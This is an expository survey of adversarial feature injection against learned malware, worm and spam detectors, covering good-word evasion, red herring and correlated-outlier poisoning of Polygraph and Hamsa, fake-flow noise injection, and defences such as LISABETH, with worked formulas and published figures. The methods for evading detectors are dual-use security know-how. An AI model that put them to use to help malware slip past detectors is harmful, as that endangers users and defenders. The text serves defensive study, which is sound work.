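# Adversarial feature injection against learned malware detectors, and decoy features as a defence

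## How a learned detector sees a program or a network message

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, running up a phone bill or taking over a machine. A malware detector decides whether a program, document or network message is malicious. Human analysts used to write the patterns, or signatures, by which detectors recognised known malware. Many still do, but there is now too much malware for them to keep up with. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the security company Kaspersky counted more than 33 million distinct malicious files in 2020. Many detectors now learn their patterns from labelled examples instead.

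A learned detector classifies a sample by its features, which are measurable properties such as a byte string, a requested permission or a called function. An attacker can often add features that the malicious function does not need (called irrelevant features, or "spurious" ones in the literature on worms) without removing anything from the sample. This is called feature injection, or an additive attack. It can change the verdict of a trained detector, and it can corrupt a detector that trains on the altered samples. Defenders can also plant decoy features, which have no diagnostic value of their own and are meant to absorb or expose what an attacker injects.

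The problem is more than twenty years old and still open. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, count detectors that treat a program as an unordered bag of features among the best available, partly because they take so little compute to run. An attacker can evade most of these detectors by adding content to the program.

### From sample to feature vector

Learning algorithms work on numbers, so the first step is to turn each sample into numbers. The usual method is to choose a fixed list of d features and represent each sample as a feature vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), where xᵢ is 1 if the sample contains feature i and 0 if it doesn't. The vector doesn't record the order or position of the features, or how many times each one occurs.

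A network worm copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in server software. A polymorphic worm also re-encodes itself at every attempt, so that no long stretch of bytes stays the same. Newsome, Karp and Song observed in *Polygraph* (2005) that such a worm still cannot vary the protocol words that steer the server towards the flawed code, or most of the address that redirects the server's execution. Other bytes, called "wildcard" bytes, can take any value without affecting the worm.

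Polygraph learns worm signatures from two sets of traffic. A separate program sorts each flow (the reassembled bytes of one connection) into a suspicious pool or an innocuous pool, using clues such as port scanning. The sorting is imperfect, and innocuous flows that land in the suspicious pool count as noise. Polygraph then collects tokens, which are contiguous byte sequences that recur in the suspicious pool. In the experiments, a token had to be at least two bytes long and occur in at least three flows. Each flow becomes a vector with one entry per token, 1 if the flow contains the token and 0 if it doesn't. Since the tokens come from the suspicious pool, whoever writes the worm can influence which features Polygraph uses.

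The second example is DREBIN, a detector for Android apps that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues built to run on a phone (*Drebin*, 2014). Without executing the app, it extracts eight sets of strings from the compiled code and the manifest, a file in which every app declares what it needs.

| Set | Source | What the strings record |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | manifest | hardware requested, such as the camera or GPS |
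| S2 | manifest | permissions requested, such as sending text messages |
| S3 | manifest | names of the app's components |
| S4 | manifest | system events and messages (intents) the app listens for |
| S5 | code | calls to functions that a permission protects |
| S6 | code | permissions both requested and actually used |
| S7 | code | calls often seen in malware, such as reading the device's identity |
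| S8 | code | network addresses |

The collection yielded roughly 545,000 different strings, so each app is represented by a vector with 545,000 places, nearly all of them 0. An app that sends premium-rate texts would have a 1 for telephony hardware and for the text-message permission, and perhaps a 0 for the permission to delete other packages.

Later detectors usually keep a much shorter list, fixed at training. In a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps, Herzog and colleagues found that 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year, and that a common vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered a median of about 27% of the strings in a test-period app. Strings outside the vocabulary do not affect the detector, including any that an attacker adds.

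### From vector to verdict

A classifier is the rule that maps a vector to a verdict. Five kinds matter here, and a simple example with three features shows how each works. The features are T (the app sends texts), S (it reads the subscriber's number) and M (it contains a map library). In this example, a malicious app has the vector (1,1,0) and a benign one has (0,1,1).

A conjunction signature is a set of features that must all be present for a match. The signature {T, S} matches (1,1,0) but not (0,1,1). Polygraph builds one by taking every token that all the suspicious flows share. For an exploit against the Apache web server, the longest string common to all samples was ordinary protocol text and matched 92.5% of harmless requests. The conjunction of all shared tokens matched 0.0024%, about three requests out of 125,301.

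Naive Bayes compares how often each feature occurs in the two classes and treats the features as independent. Suppose T is ten times as common in malware as in benign apps, S twice as common, and M a quarter as common. If only the features present count, as in Polygraph, the malicious app, with T and S, gets odds of 10 × 2 = 20 to 1, and the benign one, with S and M, gets 2 × ¼ = 1 to 2. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of scores, which the detector compares with a threshold. For the Apache exploit, the threshold was 1.99, and Polygraph gave the fragment of the overwritten address a score of 3.15. No other token scored more than 0.11, so the classification depended on that fragment.

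DREBIN uses a linear score. Every feature s has a weight w_s, and

f(x) = Σ w_s over the features present; the verdict is "malicious" if f(x) > t.

With weights of 1.2 for T, 0.6 for S and −0.9 for M, and t = 1, the malicious app scores 1.8 and the benign one −0.3. DREBIN learns its weights with a linear support vector machine, which chooses those that leave the widest margin on either side of the boundary between the classes. In the real system, the five features that contributed most to detecting FakeInstaller, a family of text-message fraud apps, had weights of 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50, and three of the five plainly concern text messages.

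A decision tree tests one feature at a time. A toy tree might check T first and return "benign" if T is 0. If T is 1, it checks M and returns "malicious" if M is 0 and "benign" otherwise. This tree classifies both apps correctly without using S.

A small neural network puts intermediate sums, called hidden units, between the features and the score. For example, a network might have hidden units h₁ = max(0, T + S − 1) and h₂ = max(0, M − T), a score of 2h₁ − h₂ and a threshold of 1. The malicious app then scores 2 and the benign one −1. The map library lowers the score only in an app that sends no texts, which a single weighted sum cannot express. But Herzog and colleagues point out that the first layer still adds up learned numbers for the features present, much as a linear detector does.

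### Counting errors

A false positive is a benign sample that the detector labels malicious, and a false negative is a malicious sample that it labels benign. Precision (P) is the share of flagged samples that are malicious. Recall (R), or the detection rate, is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high.

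Arp and colleagues tested DREBIN on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones. They trained it on two thirds of the apps and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. It caught 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Over the whole collection, those rates would mean about 5,230 detections and 1,230 false alarms, which gives a precision of 81%, a recall of 94% and an F1 of 87%.

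These figures depend on how common malware is. If one app in a thousand were malicious, the same detector would raise about 999 false alarms for every 94 detections, and precision would drop below 9%. Arp and colleagues thought a 1% false-positive rate acceptable because a typical user at the time had only about forty apps installed. At that rate, a market that scans hundreds of thousands of apps would get thousands of false alarms. The commercial scanners in their comparison had false-positive rates of 0.3% or less.

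### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates attacks by stage. In poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training data so that the detector learns to misclassify. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and modifies a sample until it is classified as benign. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, in work on worm signatures, though Newsome and colleagues had outlined one in 2005. In their red herring attack, a worm carries irrelevant tokens until signatures require them, then drops them.

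Innocent words added to a spam message may get it past the current filter. They can also corrupt the filter if it later trains on that message, because it starts to treat those words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes this effect in a poisoned filter, which marked more legitimate mail as spam (false positives).

How much an attacker can do depends on what they know. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes this knowledge as a triple: the training data, the feature space and the classification function. The triple is empty for an attacker who knows nothing. An attacker who knows the feature set and has a substitute collection of apps can estimate each feature's weight by subtracting its frequency in benign apps from its frequency in malware. One who also knows the learning algorithm can train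 a substitute detector and attack that first. The strongest attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. Demontis and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice and study it because it sets an upper limit on the damage.

Three names will do for most of what follows:

- A blind attacker does not know which features the detector reads, nor its model or scores. In some versions of the problem this attacker can still submit a sample and see the verdict.
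- An informed attacker knows the feature set, and perhaps the score, but not the model's parameters.
- A white-box attacker knows the feature set, the model and its parameters.

A detector's score is much more useful to an attacker than its verdict. From the score, the attacker can tell whether each added feature helped and by how much, while the verdict stays the same until the sample crosses the threshold.

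Knowing which features a detector uses seems to matter most to an attacker. Li and colleagues concluded from their survey of the field that this knowledge is critical when an attacker prepares an attack on a substitute detector and then uses it against the real one. Malware has no standard set of features, so the attacker has to find out which ones the detector uses. Defenders still cannot safely assume that attackers lack this knowledge. Šrndić and Laskov say in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) that attackers rarely have full knowledge of a deployed system, but that a significant amount of information about one is available from various sources.

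### Why attackers add rather than remove

In feature space, any 0 in a vector can in theory become a 1, and any 1 can become a 0. A real attacker works in problem space, the space of actual files and traffic, where an altered file must still run and do its harm.

Removing features from an app can stop it from working. An app that sends premium texts needs permission to do so, and deleting the request from the manifest causes an error when the app runs. Demontis and colleagues describe hiding a function call as possible but delicate, because the disguise may add other suspicious calls and one mistake can break the app. Adding a permission doesn't affect what the app already does. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), which attacked a neural network trained on DREBIN's features, therefore only added features to the manifest, each requiring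 one extra line.

The asymmetry between adding and removing features varies between feature sets. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) lets its simulated attackers add but not remove hardware requests, permissions and intents. They can both add and remove component names, restricted calls and network addresses. They cannot directly add or remove used permissions, which makes sense because DREBIN infers these from the calls. Adding a call can therefore also add a used-permission feature that the attacker did not choose.

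An attacker can easily add code that never executes, but Demontis and colleagues note that a detector could ignore it by analysing only the functions that the app can reach. The attacker would then have to alter code that runs, under much tighter constraints, and could not always inject many features.

An attacker can lower a linear detector's score by adding any feature with a negative weight. Adding the map library to the toy malware, for example, lowers its score from 1.8 to 0.9, below the threshold of 1, with all the malicious evidence still in place. Monotone detectors are designed to prevent this by ensuring that adding features never lowers the score. Arp and colleagues conceded in their original paper that adding benign features to malware might lower DREBIN's score.

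### Good words in spam

The effect first appeared in spam filters. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy ("maxent") filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but maxent fits its weights directly to the task of telling the classes apart. Both used just under 290,000 features, mostly words, and had thresholds set to give 10% false positives.

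They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam past the filter. The table gives the number of words needed. For attacks that used a collection of ordinary English, it gives the result for the collection that worked best against each filter.

| Words the spammer adds | Naive Bayes | Maxent | Test messages sent (naive Bayes / maxent) |
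|---|---|---|---|
| random dictionary words | score rises | score rises | none |
| common English words | 898 | 845 | none |
| words common in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| good words found by testing, in order of discovery | 59 | 20 | 3,083 / 4,262 |
| the best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 / 68,987 |

Adding random words backfired because spammers were already using them, so on average they had become a sign of spam. Choosing words by comparing ordinary English with an archive of spam worked much better and required no contact with the filter.

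The attacks in the last two rows needed only verdicts. The spammer starts with one message that passes and one that does not, and changes the passing message one word at a time until the filter only just blocks it. Adding a candidate word to this borderline message then reveals the sign of the word's weight, because the message will pass if the word is good. Sending 60,000 test messages is worthwhile for a mailing of ten million, but probably not for a filter that guards a thousand accounts.

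The maxent filter had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but attackers could evade it with fewer well-chosen words. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single word could move a message more than halfway to the threshold. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a setting that favours smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

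Spammers have one advantage over malware authors: anyone can guess that a spam filter uses words as features, and words are easy to add to a message. The passive spammer is therefore close to an informed attacker from the start, so the 112 words don't measure what a blind attacker could do to a malware detector.

Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Under the attack with the best words, naive Bayes let through 87% of the spam it had been blocking, and maxent let through 99.9%. After training on messages that contained such words, maxent blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and naive Bayes slightly more. That recovery lasts only while the defender retrains faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

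## Irrelevant features in the training data of worm detectors

Retraining gives the attacker a second opportunity, because the attacker wrote the new training samples. A worm-signature generator has this weakness from the start, since it learns about a new worm only from the worm's own traffic. The main concern in Polygraph was wrong labels, meaning innocuous flows in the suspicious pool. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that the signature can be wrong even when every label is right.

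In these attacks, each sample in the suspicious pool is a real infection attempt that also carries irrelevant features, chosen to mislead the learner. A defender could already label samples accurately by running the vulnerable server under close observation and recording which messages took control of it. This method is too slow for filtering all traffic, but it keeps innocuous flows out of the suspicious pool. However, it does not remove irrelevant features from a real worm, so accurate labelling does not prevent these attacks.

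### Red herrings that appear at random

Polygraph's conjunction signature requires every token the suspicious samples have in common. In the randomized red herring attack, the attacker picks α irrelevant features and includes each one in a sample with probability p. Suppose α is 4 and the learner has seen three samples, whose vectors over these four features are (1,1,0,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). The first two features occur in all three samples, so the signature requires them along with the tokens the exploit needs. If the next sample is (1,0,1,1), it lacks the second feature, so the signature doesn't match it.

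The false negative rate after s samples takes three steps to derive. A red herring enters the signature only if all s samples contain it, which has probability p^s. The expected number in the signature is therefore σ = αp^s. A new sample matches only if it contains all σ of them, which has probability p^σ. The share of new samples that the signature misses is then

F[s] = 1 − p^σ = 1 − p^(αp^s).

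Take α = 400, p = 0.995 and s = 100. Since 0.995^100 is about 0.606, some 242 of the 400 red herrings survive in the signature. A new sample contains all 242 with probability 0.995^242, or about 0.30, so the signature misses about 70% of new samples. Any one red herring is absent from only one sample in 200, but the signature requires so many that most samples lack at least one. (The formula treats σ as if it always equalled its average. Allowing for chance variation changes the probability of a match to (1 − p^s(1 − p))^α, which gives 70% again.)

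A higher p leaves more red herrings in the signature but makes each one more likely to appear in the next sample, so the attacker's best p balances the two effects. Substituting u = −ln p gives F[s] = 1 − exp(−αue^(−su)), which is largest at u = 1/s, or p = e^(−1/s). For 100 samples, the best p is 0.990, and the miss rate rises to 77%. At the best p, a fraction 1/e (37%) of the red herrings survive and the miss rate is 1 − e^(−α/(es)). This rate depends only on the ratio of α to s, so the attacker needs twice as many red herrings to keep the same miss rate against twice as many samples.

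The attacker has to fix p before releasing the worm, without knowing how many samples the defender will collect. The formula gives these miss rates for 400 red herrings:

| Samples seen by the learner | p = 0.900 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% |

Newsome and colleagues chose these three values as the best for 10, 200 and 500 samples, although by their formula p = 0.999 is best for about 1,000 samples. They tested the first two on an exploit for a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, so they could fit in 400 two-byte features without lengthening the message. For each point on the curve, they generated s worm samples, trained Polygraph's conjunction learner on them, and tested the resulting signature on 1,000 fresh samples. The measured miss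 rates followed the predicted curves.

Polygraph's defence against noise doesn't help here. It starts with each suspicious flow in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose shared tokens match the smallest amount of innocuous traffic. If all the worm samples end up in one cluster, the signature is the same as before, but if they end up in two, the result is worse. Suppose one cluster shares the exploit's tokens W and the red herrings 1, 2 and 3, and the other shares W and 2, 3 and 4. Merging them would give a signature requiring W, 2 and 3. Without the merge, there are two signatures, and a worm matches one only if it contains W, 2, 3 and at least one of 1 and 4.

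### Red herrings dropped one at a time

The dropped red herring attack is simpler to describe. Every sample at first contains all α irrelevant features, so the signature requires all of them. The attacker then leaves one out, and the signature matches nothing until the learner has seen a sample without that feature and issued a new signature. At that point the attacker leaves out another. If the learner updates after every sample and the attacker responds at once, the false negative rate is a step function:

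F[s] = 100% if s < α, and 0% if s ≥ α.

Four hundred red herrings therefore make the first 399 signatures useless. Unlike in the randomized attack, the attacker has to find out when a new signature is in use. The timing need not be exact, because dropping a feature late does little harm to the attack, although dropping it too early wastes the feature.

Both attacks eventually stop working as long as the defender keeps all the old samples and trains on them together with the new ones, which Newsome and colleagues assume it does. A learner that used only its latest ten samples might never converge on the right signature.

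### How far the worm gets in the meantime

A delay of a few hundred samples sounds short, but a worm is infecting machines while the learner collects them. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that scans N = 2^32 addresses at random, of which V = 1,000,000 belong to vulnerable hosts and L = 1,000 to the learner. The learner recognises every worm that reaches it, and a new signature protects every host instantly. Between one sample and the next, the worm makes N/L scans on average, about 4.3 million. If the worm has already infected I hosts and the current signature misses a share F of its samples, the expected number of new infections in that interval is

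(V − I) × (1 − (1 − F/N)^(N/L)).

The second factor is nearly F/L, so while the signature misses everything, the worm infects about a thousandth of the remaining healthy hosts for each new sample the learner receives. The worm's scanning speed does not affect this fraction, because a faster worm also reaches the learner sooner.

In the model without red herrings, the learner produces a correct signature after five samples, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 hosts, or 0.499% of the million (the paper prints .0499%). With 400 red herrings dropped one at a time, the worm infects 330,000 hosts, or 33%. The randomized version with p = 0.999 infects 305,000. Its signature never misses more than about a third of new samples, but it keeps missing some for thousands of samples. With p = 0.9, the same equation gives only about 4% of hosts, because the signature is useless at first but nearly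 perfect by the hundredth sample.

These results come from a model that favours the defender by assuming signatures are distributed instantly. No real system does this, and in the dropped attack the delay would recur up to 400 times. But the result also depends heavily on the number of monitored addresses. The share infected in the dropped attack is roughly 1 − e^(−α/L), so a learner with 10,000 addresses instead of 1,000 would limit infection by the same worm to about 4%. The attacker could respond by adding more red herrings, as long as the message has room for them.

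### Why naive Bayes resists red herrings

Polygraph's naive Bayes learner can flag a sample even if some tokens are missing. It keeps only tokens that are more common in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous pool, so no token can lower a sample's score. The detector is therefore monotone, and adding good words to a worm will not help it evade detection.

Polygraph's Bayes learner resists red herrings because it sets its threshold using innocuous traffic, keeping false positives below a chosen limit. Suppose the exploit's own tokens add 9 points to a flow's score, and so few innocuous flows score above 4 that the learner sets the threshold there. If the worm also carries red herrings that add 10 points, its samples score 19, but the innocuous scores and the threshold don't change. When the attacker drops the red herrings, the worm's score falls to 9 and the detector still catches it. A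 learner could instead set its threshold just below the lowest-scoring worm sample, which may look more natural because it gives the fewest false positives while still detecting every training sample. But that threshold would be just below 19, so the detector would miss the worm as soon as one red herring disappeared. Newsome and colleagues say that Polygraph's rule was designed with this attack in mind.

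The argument assumes that the red herrings do not occur in innocuous traffic. The correlated outlier attack uses features that do.

### The correlated outlier attack

Here the attacker looks for α irrelevant features that tend to occur together in a small but noticeable share of legitimate traffic, such as the features of one uncommon type of request. Each worm sample carries a random fraction β of them. The features then appear more often in worms than in normal traffic, so the learner counts each as evidence of a worm. A legitimate request that contains all of them can then score higher than the worm, which contains only some.

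Let q be the share of innocuous samples that contain any one of these features, and let P(W|−) be the share that contain the exploit's own tokens W. Each irrelevant feature multiplies the odds by β/q. The legitimate request gets a score of (β/q)^α. The worm gets (β/q)^(βα) for the features it carries and 1/P(W|−) for the exploit's tokens, which all worm samples contain. The legitimate request scores at least as high when

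q < β and (β/q)^(βα−α) ≤ P(W|−).

In an example with ten features, each worm sample carries three (α = 10, β = 0.3). Each feature occurs in 5% of innocuous traffic, and the exploit's tokens occur in one innocuous sample in 10,000. Each feature therefore multiplies the odds that a sample is a worm by 0.3/0.05 = 6. The legitimate request, which carries all ten features, scores 6^10, or about 60 million. The worm, which carries three features and the exploit's tokens, scores 6^3 × 10,000, or about 2.2 million. The detector therefore rates the request as 28 times more suspicious than the worm.

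No threshold can correctly separate the worm from legitimate requests that contain all ten features. A threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks those requests, and one high enough to let them through misses every worm. Under Polygraph's rule, if such requests make up a larger share of the innocuous pool than the permitted false-positive rate, the threshold rises and the detector misses 100% of worms. Otherwise, the detector blocks the requests, and the attacker has cut off one kind of legitimate traffic. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because they would all have the same composition. This attack can therefore prevent a correct signature permanently, whereas the red herring attacks only delay one.

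The attacker cannot see the innocuous pool and has to guess q, but the guess can be fairly inaccurate. With the other numbers as above, the condition holds for any q up to about 2% with five features, about 8% with ten, and about 26% with a hundred. A hundred features that reliably occur together would be hard to find, so Newsome and colleagues consider small numbers of features the most practical.

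The attack works because naive Bayes treats the features as independent. Ten features that always arrive together are one piece of evidence, but the learner counts it ten times. Estimating how often the whole set occurs would show that no worm sample contains all ten. Newsome and colleagues think the attack might extend to learners without the independence assumption, but they give only the general condition for this and say the outcome depends on the implementation.

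The attack is easier if the attacker can also get traffic into the training pools. The attacker can add flows to the suspicious pool that contain all ten irrelevant features and none of the exploit's tokens, which makes the features look more suspicious and the tokens less so. If these flows make up half the pool, the limit on q in the example rises from 8% to about 19%.

Poisoning the innocuous pool also helps the attacker. Polygraph proposed using old traffic for that pool, recorded before the attacker could have known what the exploit would look like. But the irrelevant features don't depend on the exploit, so a patient attacker can plant them in legitimate-looking traffic long before finding a vulnerability. The attacker will then know more accurately how often they occur.

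A spammer could do the same with words typical of a job offer. Users who foresee that marking these messages as spam will make the filter block real offers may hesitate to mark them.

### Fake flows with the wrong label

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) attacked the labels instead. Their simulated worm sends one or two fake flows to the same host with each real infection attempt. The fakes resemble the worm but lack the bytes that the exploit needs. Many flow classifiers sort flows by sender, by whether they reached a decoy machine that no legitimate user contacts, or by how often each byte value occurs in them. Any of these tests would put the fakes in the suspicious pool with the worm.

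To mislead the conjunction learner, the attacker puts the same few random strings in each worm sample and the fake that accompanies it. Polygraph's clustering first merges the flows whose shared tokens are rarest in innocuous traffic. Two worm samples share the exploit's tokens, which may be only a few bytes long, while a worm and its fake share more bytes. If a byte matches innocuous traffic with probability b, ten shared bytes match with probability b^10 and two with b^2, so the clustering merges the worm with its fake first. Once every worm is paired with its fake, the pairs have only ordinary protocol text in common, so the clustering stops. A signature from one of these clusters requires random strings that no later worm will contain.

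For the Bayes learner, the attacker takes a string that occurs in 5% to 20% of normal traffic and cuts it into overlapping pieces. For example, a 15-byte string yields seven nine-byte pieces. The fakes carry the pieces, and the learner treats each piece as separate evidence of a worm. A legitimate message that contains the original string therefore collects the scores of all the pieces. This resembles the correlated outlier attack, except that the attacker does not need to look for features that happen to occur together, because overlapping pieces of one string always do. In one of the published signatures, the exploit's own token scored 8.47 and no piece scored more than 1.74, but the eleven listed pieces of a single string added up to 15.6.

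Polygraph was not publicly available, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from its description. They trained it on 100,459 innocuous web requests and tested it on another 217,164 requests and 100 simulated worms. With ten worm samples and one fake for each, the highest Bayes threshold that caught every worm gave false positives on 11.74% of the innocuous pool, and any higher threshold missed all the worms.

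They then tried to defeat three kinds of signature at once: conjunctions, Bayes signatures, and token-subsequence signatures, which require the shared tokens to occur in a fixed order. The suspicious pool contained five worm samples and their fakes. An attack on conjunction or token-subsequence signatures counted as a success if no signature matched the worm. An attack on Bayes signatures counted as a success if catching the worm meant more than 1% false positives. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded for two choices of the strings to be cut up.

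| Signature | First strings, 1 fake per worm | First strings, 2 fakes | Second strings, 1 fake | Second strings, 2 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The first pair of columns comes from 45 runs per setting and the second from 20, so the 20% figure represents four successes. The Bayes result is the best supported. Polygraph's designers had reported that their system tolerated suspicious pools with up to 80% noise, but they had drawn that noise at random from ordinary traffic. In these experiments, one fake per worm, or 50% noise, was usually enough to spoil a given type of signature, though not all three at once.

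Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering out the cut-up strings, but this looked impractical because they had found about 300 candidates in just 5,000 flows and a worm could switch between them. They also considered letting each byte of a message count towards only one token. That would stop overlapping pieces from multiplying the score, although an attacker could still use several separate strings, probably with less effect.

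The two groups disagreed about how much it would help to label the training data more accurately. Newsome and colleagues thought that monitoring the server closely would keep the fakes out of it, because a fake never takes control of anything. Perdisci and colleagues objected that such monitoring worked mainly for worms that attack applications, not the operating system. Even if Newsome and colleagues are right, accurate labels stop only the fakes, not the red herrings or the correlated outlier attack.

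Research on malware classifiers still makes this distinction. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) separates dirty-label attacks, which change the labels of training samples, from clean-label attacks, which keep the labels and change the content. Label spoofing, the subject of *Trust Under Siege* (2025), is a modern attack similar to fake flows. The attacker puts a known malicious artifact into an Android app that remains harmless in use. Antivirus products flag the app, and a detector trained on their verdicts learns from a harmless app labelled as malware.

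*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) credits the red herring attack with first suggesting that an attacker can cause failures without controlling labels. That attack relies on the later sample lacking the planted features, whereas newer clean-label attacks rely on the later sample containing them. In the version that *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies, the attacker adds a set of influential features to benign training samples, which keep their correct label. The classifier learns to associate those features with benign software, and the attacker later adds them to malware.

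### Hamsa: stop adding tokens sooner

The conjunction learner is vulnerable to red herrings because it uses every token it can find. Li, Sanghi and colleagues (2006) designed the signature generator Hamsa as an improvement on Polygraph. Hamsa is more selective and builds a signature one token at a time. At step i, it considers only tokens that keep the signature's false-positive rate below a limit u(i), and picks the one that lets the signature match the largest number of suspicious flows. It stops as soon as the false-positive rate is low enough.

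Newsome and colleagues compared Hamsa and Polygraph under the randomized attack with 400 red herrings, p = 0.995 and 100 samples. Hamsa missed 5% of new worms and Polygraph missed 70%. By the earlier arithmetic, Hamsa's miss rate corresponds to about ten red herrings in the signature, compared with 242 for Polygraph.

Li and colleagues also describe a final refinement step, which adds to the signature every token shared by the suspicious flows it already matches. This would presumably bring back most of the surviving red herrings, so the 5% probably applies only to the step-by-step search. The refined signature still matches those flows, but it can match fewer future worms.

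Something similar happened by accident in Hamsa's own tests. A program for generating polymorphic worms padded them with English words, and one two-letter token ended up in 95% of the samples. If the suspicious pool was small, every worm in it could contain the token. Hamsa then required the token and missed the 5% of later worms that lacked it. The chance that every sample contains such a token is 60% in a pool of ten and 0.6% in a pool of 100. Li and colleagues recommended a pool of about 100 samples for unknown worms.

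Hamsa also guarantees a limit on missed worms. If a fraction w of the suspicious pool is real worm traffic, the signature misses at most a share σ(1 − w)/w of those worms, where σ here is the sum of the limits u(i). This holds because a wrong token can be chosen at a step only by covering noise, and the limits cap how much noise it can cover. With limits of 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, σ is 0.35, and the bound is 1.84% for a pool with 5% noise, 3.89% for 10% and 8.75% for 20%.

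The guarantee requires the exploit's own tokens to be rare enough in normal traffic to meet the limits, and it assumes that the noise looks like normal traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the fake flows of Perdisci's group could break the second assumption. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that the bound covers only worms already in the pool, while red herrings are meant to make the detector miss later ones.

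Hamsa holds up better than Polygraph when the noise is ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues devised a "token-fit" attack in which each worm sample carries 40 tokens copied from the innocuous flows in the same suspicious pool, which is meant to make Polygraph's clustering group worms with noise. In two trials with 50 samples and 50% noise, Hamsa found the correct signature, while Polygraph's signature missed every worm. They also gave a theoretical example in which 1% noise is enough to make the clustering go wrong.

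### What unpredictable tie-breaking adds

In the dropped red herring attack, every sample initially contains every red herring, so the red herrings all cover the suspicious pool equally well. Hamsa picks only some of them for its signature, and if the attacker cannot predict which, the signature will usually still match after a single red herring is dropped. Newsome and colleagues concluded that the simplest form of the attack fails in that case, but noted that Hamsa's description does not seem to define how it breaks such ties. When two signatures are otherwise equal, the published scoring rule predictably favours the longer one, but it doesn't determine which individual tokens Hamsa chooses.

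If the attacker can't predict which red herrings a signature will contain, evasion is still possible but uses up more of them each time. Suppose the signature contains ten of the 400, chosen at random. An attacker who drops half of the 400 has about a 99.9% chance of dropping at least one of the ten. But halving the supply each time makes it last only eight or nine rounds instead of 400. In the spread model, the defender would lose about 1% of hosts over nine useless signatures, compared with 33% over 400.

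The attacker can also remove the ties between red herrings by adding flows to the suspicious pool that contain some of them more often than others. Hamsa will then tend to pick the most common red herring first, and the attacker knows which one that is. Newsome and colleagues estimated that n such flows could force up to n rounds of relearning.

### LISABETH: keep every sufficient signature

Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues (2008), in *LISABETH*, took this further with an attack that keeps the exploit's tokens out of Hamsa's signature altogether. The worm sends real samples, which contain both the exploit's tokens and a fixed set of fake ones, and harmless samples, which contain only the fakes. If it sends 60 real samples and 40 harmless ones, the fakes appear in all 100 and the exploit's tokens in only 60. As long as the fakes are rare enough in normal traffic, Hamsa picks a fake at every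 step. Additional flows containing only some of the fakes determine the order in which Hamsa picks them.

In the test, 20 fake tokens were enough to make Hamsa produce a single signature consisting entirely of fakes. That signature missed every new worm once the attacker stopped including the fake tokens. The system also discards flows that match an existing signature, so the old worm samples could no longer be used to learn a better one.

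Hamsa is vulnerable because it commits to one token at a time. LISABETH, the replacement that Cavallaro and colleagues built, looks for every combination of tokens that covers enough of the suspicious pool and matches little enough innocuous traffic. It stops extending a combination once its false-positive rate is acceptable. This may produce several signatures, some made of fake tokens, but at least one should contain only tokens that the exploit needs. In the tests, LISABETH produced such a signature for every worm, including under the attack that defeated Hamsa. Its design also includes a filter that accepts only a few flows from each source address, so that a single machine cannot fill the pool. The filter had to be off for the test of the attack because it would have removed most of the attacker's flows.

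Shorter signatures match more innocent traffic. The average false-positive rate was 0.095% of flows, which Cavallaro and colleagues call comparable to Hamsa's. It is about forty times the rate of Polygraph's conjunction signature for the Apache exploit, though the traffic and mix of worms differed. The rule also accepts any single signature with a false-positive rate below 1.875%. An attacker who takes fake tokens from legitimate traffic might therefore get several signatures accepted, each blocking a little of that traffic.

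Cavallaro and colleagues claim that LISABETH resists all poisoning of the suspicious pool if every working worm sample contains the exploit's fixed tokens. The resistance also depends on real worms making up at least the minimum share of the pool that a signature must cover. Enough fake flows from enough infected machines could push real worms below that share, and the address filter would be less useful against many sources than against one.

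Newsome and colleagues doubted that such adjustments could make extracting common byte patterns safe. They recommended semantic analysis, which observes the server to find which bytes cause the infection, and learners such as Winnow, which has a proven limit on its number of mistakes. Venkataraman, Blum and Song later proved in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008) that an attacker with enough convincing irrelevant tokens can force some minimum number of mistakes on any learner of this type, even if every label is correct.

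## What a learner can guarantee when the relevant features are unknown

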